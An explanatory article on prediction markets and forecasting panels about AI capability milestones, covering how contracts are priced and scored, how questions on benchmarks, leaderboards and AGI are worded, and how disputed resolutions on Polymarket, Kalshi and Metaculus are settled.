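# Forecasting markets on AI capability milestones: how questions resolve, why forecasters disagree about exponential progress, and how accurate they have been

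## How a market turns opinions about AI into probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Some contracts are about AI, such as whether a system will reach a certain score on a test by a certain date, or which company will have the highest-ranked model at the end of a month. People also forecast these kinds of events without trading, on websites that combine probability estimates or as paid members of a panel. For a yes/no question, the result is a number between 0 and 100%, which journalists and researchers commonly read as the probability of the event.

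The academic case for such markets goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner can. Google, Microsoft and the CIA later experimented with small internal markets. By 2026 the public exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket handled billions of dollars of trades a month, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026), although sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. AI is a small part of this business. Asterisk counted dozens of markets on which AI laboratories would have the top models on certain dates, with about $25 million in volume.

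### One contract from trade to payout

Polymarket traders can bet on whether an AI model will score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 31 December 2026. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. Its problems resemble those that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A Yes share pays $1 if a model reaches the score in time, a No share pays $1 if none does, and the losing share pays nothing. The market is small, with 189 traders and $58,279 in volume listed on Struct's trading data page, *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*

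Suppose Yes shares cost 40 cents. Ana puts the chance of Yes at 55% and buys 100 shares for $40. Ben, who puts it at 25%, takes the other side and buys 100 No shares for $60. Together they have paid $1 for each pair of shares, and whoever is right collects the full dollar. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* describes the same arrangement.

Ana thinks a Yes share has a 0.55 probability of paying $1, so to her it is worth 55 cents on average. She paid 40 cents, so she expects to gain 15 cents a share. Ben thinks a No share is worth 75 cents, and he paid 60. Each expects to make $15 on the hundred shares, and at least one of them is mistaken. In general, a trader who believes the probability is q, and sees a price of p, expects to gain q − p on each Yes share, or p − q on each No share if the price looks too high. The price responds to opinion because traders act on these expected gains.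 Buyers use up the cheapest offers and the next ones cost more, so the price rises until nobody with money to spare still thinks it is too low.

A month later a laboratory reports a much better score, and buyers bid the price up to 70 cents. Ana can sell for $70 and keep a profit of $30 without waiting for the deadline. If the news has raised her estimate to 80%, she may prefer to hold, since each share is still worth 10 cents more to her than the price. If a model reaches 90% in time, her shares pay $100 and Ben loses his $60. If none does, Ben collects the $100 and Ana loses her $40. Fees and forgone interest reduce these profits, especially on contracts with years to run. The example assumes that everyone agrees on whether the event happened, which is not always true.

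The displayed price is less exact than it looks. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest a seller will accept. If those are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%, but anyone who wants to trade at once has to pay 40 cents for a Yes share or 66 cents for a No share. Someone who puts the chance at 36% or 39% therefore has no immediate trade worth making. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be out of date on a quiet contract. The gap on Kalshi is sometimes so wide that a Yes and a No contract together cost more than $1.50, though the pair will pay exactly $1.

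### Why the price is not quite the average opinion

Even with no gap between buying and selling prices, a price of 33 cents need not mean that traders' average estimate is 33%. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price in a simple market where every trader has a fixed budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks too cheap. At 33 cents, a dollar buys about three Yes shares but only one and a half No shares. Each Yes share is paired with a No share, so the No buyers must bring about twice as much money. A third of the money therefore belongs to people who think the chance is higher than 33%, but the price does not show how much higher. If the price is p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², or between 11% and 55% at 33 cents. At 50 cents the range is 25% to 75%.

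The problem is milder when traders are cautious, and few people stake everything they have on a small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) modeled more cautious traders in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution, a trader's purchases rise in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different views from poorer ones. With other degrees of caution, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average when beliefs spanned only 10 points. The error grew as beliefs spread out and was largest for prices near zero or $1.

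Beliefs about AI vary widely. When Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of revenue from newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the top quarter expected more than half and the bottom quarter less than 10%. The price on an AI question is probably best read as a rough average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much money each trader bets.

### Exchanges, platforms and panels

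Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms (Le, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, 2026). Both reward traders for being more accurate than the current price, so someone whose estimate matches the price has nothing to gain from trading on it, even if the estimate is excellent.

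Manifold works in much the same way, but its currency, called mana, is play money. New users receive 1,000 mana free and cannot turn it into cash, so they compete for standing among other users. Anyone can write a question, which Kalshi and Polymarket do not allow, so Manifold can host questions about AI that no exchange would consider worth listing. The person who writes a question normally also decides the answer.

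Members of the forecasting platform Metaculus enter a probability, which they can revise later, rather than buying anything. The site publishes a "community prediction" based on the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The median is the middle value, so one very confident member has little influence. If three people say 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 30%, although the average is 47%. On an exchange, the third person could have staked a large sum and pushed the probability up. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the rewards as places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals, and cash prizes in some tournaments.

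Invited panels pay people mainly for taking part. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its first three rounds included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 for a year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. They add prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued written reasons. The payments can attract people who might never open a trading account, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Prizes can also distort forecasts, because if only the top few forecasters win anything, a bold forecast may have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

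### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers often judge forecasts by their calibration and Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

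The table applies the Brier score to five invented forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.94, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.188. Most of the total comes from questions C and D, where the forecaster gave the wrong outcome the higher probability.

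The simplest check of calibration compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. The five forecasts average 60%, and three of the five events happened (60%). A closer check makes the same comparison within groups of forecasts. The three forecasts above 50% average 80%, and two of those three events happened (67%). The two below 50% average 30%, and one of those two events happened (50%). The forecasts match the outcomes much less closely within these groups, but the groups are so small that one different outcome would change the percentages a lot.

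Calibration alone is a weak test. A second forecaster who answered 60% to all five questions would be perfectly calibrated on this set without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Rules with this property are called "proper", and Levy notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025) that the Brier score has it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, which awards points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to the correct answer. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. Under this rule, they would average 0.58 points by answering 70% and 0.70 by answering 100%, so they do better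 by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, their expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%.

That 0.21 is also the best expected score on a question whose true probability is 70%. On a question whose answer is nearly certain, almost anyone can score close to zero. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and a platform can look accurate because its questions were easy.

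### How many settled questions a verdict needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 separate events a 70% chance. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 28 should happen, but luck will move the count up or down. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that movement, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, or about 7 percentage points. In roughly 95% of cases, the share of events that happen would fall between 56% and 84%. So if only 24 events happen, or 60%, this record is not enough to tell whether the forecaster was overconfident or unlucky. Halving the standard error would take 160 questions.

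The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but the outcomes of AI questions are often correlated. One strong new model can settle several questions in the same direction on the same day. A standard correction divides the number of questions, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two outcomes. With 40 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the record carries about as much information as 8 independent questions, and the standard error rises to 16 percentage points.

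Heavy trading does not solve this, because every trade in a contract shares the same outcome. Le analyzed 353 million trades across 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Even after a conservative adjustment for trades that depend on the same event, roughly half of the variation in measured calibration between types of market looked like estimation noise.

### Linear and exponential growth

Many forecasts about AI extend a trend. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at a and has a doubling time of D reaches a × 2^(t/D) after time t. Both columns below start at 10. Every six months, the linear one gains 10 and the exponential one doubles.

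| Months from start | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 30 | 40 |
| 18 | 40 | 80 |
| 24 | 50 | 160 |

A benchmark score cannot follow the right-hand column for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. When Murphy and colleagues asked the panel about FrontierMath in 2025, the best score was 19%. Two doublings would bring it to 76%, and a third is impossible. Other measures of capability have no such limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later LEAP survey that asked about one of these measures, the length of task an AI system can complete. The evaluation group METR measures this length in human working time.

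After six months the two columns are identical, so a forecaster could not use the measurements up to that point to decide which one to extend. That choice determines what the forecaster thinks a contract is worth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the quantity reaches 100 within two years. Someone who extends the straight line expects 50 by then and would buy No, while someone who extends the exponential expects 160 and would buy Yes. At a price of 50 cents, the two would trade with each other even though they agree on every measurement so far.

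## How questions about AI milestones are worded

A market question about AI progress has to use an observable event to stand for that progress, such as a test score, a place in a ranking, a feat, an announcement, a vote or a sum of money. The event and the progress readers have in mind can each occur without the other. Two markets with almost the same title can also pay out on different events.

### Benchmark scores

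The FrontierMath contract described earlier is the simplest type. It names a test, a minimum score of 90% and a deadline. The test measures how many hard problems with checkable answers a model can solve, and leaves out other parts of a mathematician's work, such as choosing a problem worth solving. The organization that runs the test can affect the result by correcting faulty problems or changing how it runs the models. AI companies can also affect it by deciding when to release a model and how much computing power to use on each answer.

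Faulty problems matter more as scores approach 100%. If 12% of the official answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 88%, and people who had bet on a higher score would lose.

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Systems then score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that writing a test on which models scored zero was once almost too easy but now takes more cleverness. A question with a five-year deadline can easily outlast interest in its test, and companies have little reason to publish scores on a test that their models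 have saturated.

### First place on a leaderboard

Most of the monthly "best AI model" markets use the ranking on Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes give each model an Elo score, as in chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the ranking, cautions that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not absolute ability.

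In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1503. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of direct comparisons, so Gemini should win about 53% of its comparisons with Claude. A market on first place would still pay Google's backers in full and Anthropic's nothing.

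In October 2026 Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. The market was about which answers visitors to one website would prefer, so a trader could think that OpenAI had the best system for programming or science and still give it less than 1%. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reads too much into the odds by treating them as traders' judgment of each company's technical strength.

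The rules differ even between markets that use this ranking. The table compares two sets of Kalshi terms, *TOPAI* and the later *TOPMODEL*, with two Accrue markets from late 2025, *Which company has best AI model end of November?* and *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

| Contract | What has to happen | If two models tie |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, TOPAI | A company has the top-ranked model on any day before the date | The tie does not count as first place |
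| Kalshi, TOPMODEL | A named model is top-ranked at 10 am Eastern time on the date | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Accrue, November | A company has the highest score at noon on 30 November, style control off | Alphabetical order of company names |
| Accrue, December | A company has the highest score at noon on 31 December, style control on | Alphabetical order of company names |

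Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting on the votes. A model whose long, neatly formatted answers please voters may rank first without the adjustment and third with it, so two markets on the "top AI model" for the same month can have different winners.

Ties are common under Kalshi's terms, because both contracts use a rank that treats models as equal when the margin of error is too wide to separate them. Google's two best models were seven points apart in November 2026. If Arena had ranked them joint first, TOPMODEL would have paid on the one with the higher score. Read literally, TOPAI would have paid nobody for that day, not even people who had bet on Google, because its rule makes no exception for two models from the same company. TOPAI can also pay on several companies if the lead changes before the date, so its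 prices can properly add up to more than $1.

Companies influence these markets by choosing when to release models, and they can tune models to please voters. Arena also influences them by requiring a new model to receive enough votes before it enters the ranking, so even the best model in the world may not appear if it is released two days before the deadline.

Other leaderboards score answers automatically. One Kalshi market pays out on the company with the highest coding average on LiveBench at 10 am Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite its questions. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Kalshi listed nine companies, and Yes shares in all nine pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. An eight-member panel gave that outcome a 9.5% chance. If the panel was right, one Yes share in each of the nine companies was worth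 90.5 cents in total. An unlisted company could plausibly win, since Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place in August with a modified version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 82.47, compared with 81.45 for Moonshot's own version, so a company can move up the leaderboard by improving another company's model.

### Feats, announcements, panels and money

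Feats are easier to picture than scores, but questions about them need equally careful wording. In September 2025, OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level in the International Collegiate Programming Contest. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), its system solved 11 of the 12 problems with its first answer and the hardest one on its ninth submission, while the best human team solved 11. A question on whether an AI would outscore every human team would have resolved Yes, but one that required a correct first answer to every problem would have resolved No. OpenAI also used an ensemble of models, so a question about "an AI model" would have needed a rule on whether an ensemble counts. A contest result gives little information about how reliably a system can repeat its performance. It also depends on the problems and conditions the organizers choose, and a company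 can cause a question to resolve No by not entering.

Questions about whether a company will announce a milestone are easy to check, but they measure only what the company says. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* resolves to Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. The rule doesn't define AGI, so OpenAI could make the answer Yes by applying a loose definition to a weak system, or keep it at No by avoiding the term.

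Kalshi has a similar contract. Its regulator, the CFTC, lists it in *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" The Solflare app titles it *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, although the contract still resolves based on an announcement. Someone who sees only the Solflare title would take the price for a forecast about technology.

Insiders have an advantage on such questions. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting with confidential information, as bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a week. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* bar trading by people with material non-public information and by employees of the organization that supplies the result.

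Some questions are resolved by a panel's vote, which can cover things that no single test does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP survey whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is much closer to what people usually mean by AGI than a test score is. But nobody can measure performance on every task in every occupation, so panelists would have to vote on a general impression, and whoever selects the panelists influences the vote. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so a system at the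 92nd percentile would meet the first definition but not the second.

Economic quantities show whether people will pay for AI, or expect others to. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the possible values into seven brackets, and at one point traders gave a 65.5% chance to the range from $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. A company's valuation also depends on interest rates, competition and investors' mood. Prices for computing are even harder to interpret. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts* describes a contract on whether an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip will be at least $2.50 an hour on 15 March 2027. Booming demand for AI could raise the price, but the arrival of newer chips could lower it during the same boom.

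The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* included revenue in a survey alongside benchmark scores. Revenue questions need to specify the period measured, because when a company grows fast, its annual rate can be much higher than its total for the year. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January and its revenue grows by 10% a month. It earns $2.85 billion in December, which is an annual rate of $34 billion, but its total for the year is only $21 billion. A question on whether revenue will "reach $30 billion" would resolve Yes by the annual rate and No by the total. If the question accepts either figure, the company can influence the answer by choosing which one to publish.

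### Metaculus's two questions on general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions ask for a date rather than a probability, and each combines several requirements. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse in text and try to tell the program from a person.
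- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

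The LessWrong forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the system fail. The argument was reasonable, but another task seems to have been harder. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

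Those are three different models and the question requires a single one, but this is a small obstacle because a newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did. The limit on SAT exams is a bigger obstacle, since companies train models on vast amounts of text and rarely publish a full list of it. The Atari game looks likely to come last, partly because a company selling an office assistant gains little by teaching it an old video game in under 100 hours. The date the question resolves may therefore depend as much on when somebody tries to train a model on the game as on when AI becomes capable of it. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No, citing the game and the requirement of a unified system.

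The harder question, Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges must ask questions designed to expose the machine. The AI needs to pass only once, if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed, but the question doesn't specify a pass mark. A separate Metaculus question on long Turing tests requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

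The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on exam questions that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across many academic subjects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, has an older, stricter version of this requirement that also demands at least 75% in every subject. Under the older wording, a faulty answer key in one subject could have delayed the question's resolution indefinitely. The Manifold market resolves according to the Metaculus question, so a trader who reads only the copy may be betting on a condition that no longer applies.

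The last requirement is a score of 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming benchmark, with one answer allowed per problem. This limit matters a great deal because a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

The robot requirement is the most likely of these to be met last. The two sets of written questions are old, and language models have improved at such tests much faster than robots have at handling small parts. The Turing test could also be late, since somebody has to organize it and AI companies usually train their models to say that they are machines. The system must also be "unified", so the program that assembles the car should be able to report its progress aloud.

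The question resolves positively only if every requirement is met, so its probability by any date cannot be higher than that of the least likely requirement. Suppose someone gives the exam questions a 98% chance by the end of 2028, APPS 95%, the Turing test 70% and the robot 40%. The probability of meeting all four is at most 40%, and is 26% if they are independent. If success on both the exam questions and APPS became certain, the 26% would rise only to 28%. A forecast on this question therefore depends largely on robotics, and impressive news about language models should change it very little.

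According to the Manifold copy, the question can also resolve through a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or by majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The question could therefore resolve without the system building a toy car. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the weaker milestone in November 2027 and the harder one in June 2033, so the difference in requirements added more than five years to the forecast.

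### Choices that change the answer

A question writer can set a deadline or leave the date open. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) accepts dates up to 2081. At one point its forecasters gave a 25% chance of success by July 2025, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by November 2029, so one question provided probabilities for many deadlines. A series of contracts with different deadlines can also provide probabilities for several dates. On Solflare, the chance of an OpenAI announcement was 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, which implies 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 combined.

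Forecasters' accuracy is harder to judge on questions that ask when an event will happen, because these resolve only once it does. A question with a deadline resolves by then whether or not the event happens. If researchers in 2026 looked at open-date questions from 2021 with median forecasts of 2030, every resolved question would be about an event that happened earlier than the median forecast. The forecasters would seem to have underestimated progress even if their dates were perfectly calibrated, because the questions about later events would still be open.

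A question with a 90% threshold counts scores of 89.9% and 20% equally as failures. Having forecasters predict the score itself preserves the difference. Metaculus used this format in *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022) for scores on the easiest problems from 2022 to 2025, but the question drew only 43 forecasters and was still unresolved after it closed. Exchanges favor thresholds, probably because they are easier to trade and report.

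Question writers must also decide whether a company's unreleased models count. They count if a question resolves on an announcement by OpenAI, because the announcement could describe a system that nobody outside the company has used. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model*, a market on the Arena score of the next model from Elon Musk's company, requires a release to the general public and ignores version names that appear on the website by mistake. If no score appears by the end of the seventh day, the market resolves No. Public access can also be temporary. 商傳媒 reported that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July with new safety filters that also blocked some harmless requests. A question about the best model available on 20 June would therefore have excluded Claude Fable 5.

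Limits on tools and spending determine whether a question is about a model or about everything a company can build around it. A system with internet access may be able to look up an answer, and a large budget pays for thousands of attempts. The LEAP definition caps the cost at five times that of human labor. Without a cap, a system that did an accountant's work for $10 million a year would count as a replacement for accountants.

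Finally, the source may disappear. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* stays open until the Arena ranking returns and switches to another source if it never does. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves No if the ranking is permanently lost. Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms leave the payouts to the exchange's rulebook. These clauses affect prices even while the ranking is available. Someone who is 95% sure that a model will reach a score, but sees a separate 3% chance that the website will permanently close before then, should pay at most 92 cents for a Yes share in the second market.

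### Precision against relevance

Writers add these details so that strangers can agree on the answer, but each one is another way for the event to differ from what people wanted to know. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* illustrates this problem. Its creator worried that a rigid system might satisfy all the Metaculus criteria without being truly general, and a handful of traders put the chance of that at 76%. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is closer to the real concern but requires traders to predict one person's feelings. The "weak AGI" market relied instead on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts were biased.

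Small changes in how a milestone is defined can have large effects on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for full automation of labor. Framing the same definition differently changed answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also found that even with a fixed definition, people with similar training and the same data still disagree substantially, so better wording would remove only part of the disagreement.

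One way to reduce the problem is to ask several precise questions about a vague claim, such as "AI can do research mathematics". Ana, the trader from the earlier example, thinks that AI systems are already excellent at proving theorems they are given, but she is less sure that they can decide which problems are worth working on. The table lists four questions based on this claim, all with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

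| Question | Ana's reasoning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI company announce that one of its systems, released or not, proved a previously open theorem during 2027? | Almost certain, and companies like to publicize such results | 99% |
| Will a refereed journal publish an AI's proof of an open problem, with records showing no human mathematical help after the problem was set? | 99% that a suitable proof exists, 70% that the records satisfy the referees and the journal publishes in time | 69% |
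| Will a public model score at least 95% on a secret set of 200 research-level problems, with one attempt each and at most $50 of computing per problem? | 80% that a model is good enough within the budget, 60% that the answer key has few enough mistakes | 48% |
| Will most of a panel of 50 named mathematicians agree that a public system can choose and carry out a research program as well as a typical professor? | 30% that a system can do it. If so, 60% that most of the panel agrees; if not, 5% | 22% |

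The last figure is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. Ana's answers range from 21.5% to 99%, although her view of AI doesn't change. Slow journals account for much of the gap between the first two answers, and possible mistakes in an answer key lower the third. Her doubts about choosing problems make much difference only in the fourth.

The four numbers are consistent because none of these events guarantees another. They would be inconsistent if Ana gave 48% to a public model passing the secret test and 40% to any model, public or internal, passing it under the same conditions. A pass by a public model counts in both cases, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first.

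## Who decides the outcome, and which AI questions caused trouble

Once a question closes, somebody has to compare its wording with what happened and declare an answer. Staff do this on Metaculus and Kalshi, while on Manifold it is normally the person who wrote the question. The writer knows what the question was meant to find out, which helps in odd cases, but everyone's bets depend on one user's judgment.

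Staff still have to choose between the letter of a rule and its purpose. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number. A market on a benchmark score could also pay out on the first number if a company published a result and corrected it a day later.

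### Polymarket's proposals and votes

Polymarket leaves most decisions to its users and to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Polymarket uses a separate automatic price feed for markets on whether a price will go up or down. For other markets, Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* gives these steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount.
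3. If nobody does, the answer becomes final. The proposer gets the bond back with a reward of about $5, and nobody can challenge the answer later.
4. If somebody does, UMA holders vote. A proposer who loses the vote loses the bond.

A proposer who owns no shares can gain $5 or lose $750, so they need to be more than 99.3% sure of winning to profit on average. A trader with 20,000 Yes shares in a market where the true answer is No has much more to gain, because a false Yes proposal that got through would make their otherwise worthless shares pay $20,000. Risking the $750 bond would be profitable on average if the chance of nobody objecting within two hours were above 3.6%.

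The bond is therefore a weak defense in a large market, and the system relies on other traders to watch for wrong resolutions. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes the same point in its account of a baseball market that settled wrongly. Fewer people watch small AI markets, though there is also less money in them to steal.

The voters also have money at stake. They lock up UMA tokens to vote, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore gains by voting with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. A voter who thinks the rules favor Yes but expects most others to vote No has a financial incentive to vote No.

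Astral Codex Ten explains why this usually produces the right answer anyway. Voters trying to guess each other's votes need an obvious answer to agree on, and the true one is normally the most obvious. If someone buys a lot of tokens to force through a false answer, other people can profit by voting against them. The UMA token is also worth more if people trust its rulings. But all holders share the loss if the token's value falls, while a voter who also owns shares in the disputed market keeps the whole gain from a false ruling.

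Astral Codex Ten counts one clear breakdown, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In March 2025 a group of Yes holders pushed for a Yes ruling when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee arrived and recommended No. Voters nearly always follow the company's recommendation, because each expects the others to, but this time they could not switch to No quickly enough. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes, and 99% of the vote went that way. So the company's staff usually determine the outcome of a disputed case, even though they don't formally decide it.

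A lawsuit reported by Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, alleges that the settlement process is open to manipulation. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company was testing a redesign in October 2026 with "modular oracles", which could let different markets settle in different ways.

### Zelensky's suit

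Most disputes are about what words mean, and the best-known one was about "suit". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war with Russia ended. Traders bet more than $100 million over several months on whether he would, according to Astral Codex Ten. When he wore a dark jacket to the Pope's funeral in spring 2025, most news organizations did not call it a suit, and the voters ruled No.

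He then wore something similar to a NATO summit in June. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* found traders split over that month's market. By then, some news organizations had begun to call the outfit a "suit". The voters were supposed to follow both their earlier ruling and the media consensus, which now conflicted. They switched sides several times before settling on No. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. Everyone had seen the photographs, so better evidence would not have settled the dispute.

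Other markets have led to disputes over equally ordinary words. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg, 2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's own US exchange would go "live" by the end of 2025. The company had opened the exchange to a small group of testers. AI companies often do the same with new models, so a question about a model's release could easily cause a similar dispute.

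Two exchanges can also disagree about the same event. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Kalshi had called Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on it.

### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between two AI safety researchers on whether an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Paul Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

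Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If no AI did, that person would trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%). Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

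Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to slightly different terms. They took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI test that required the system to be open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his prediction that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest.

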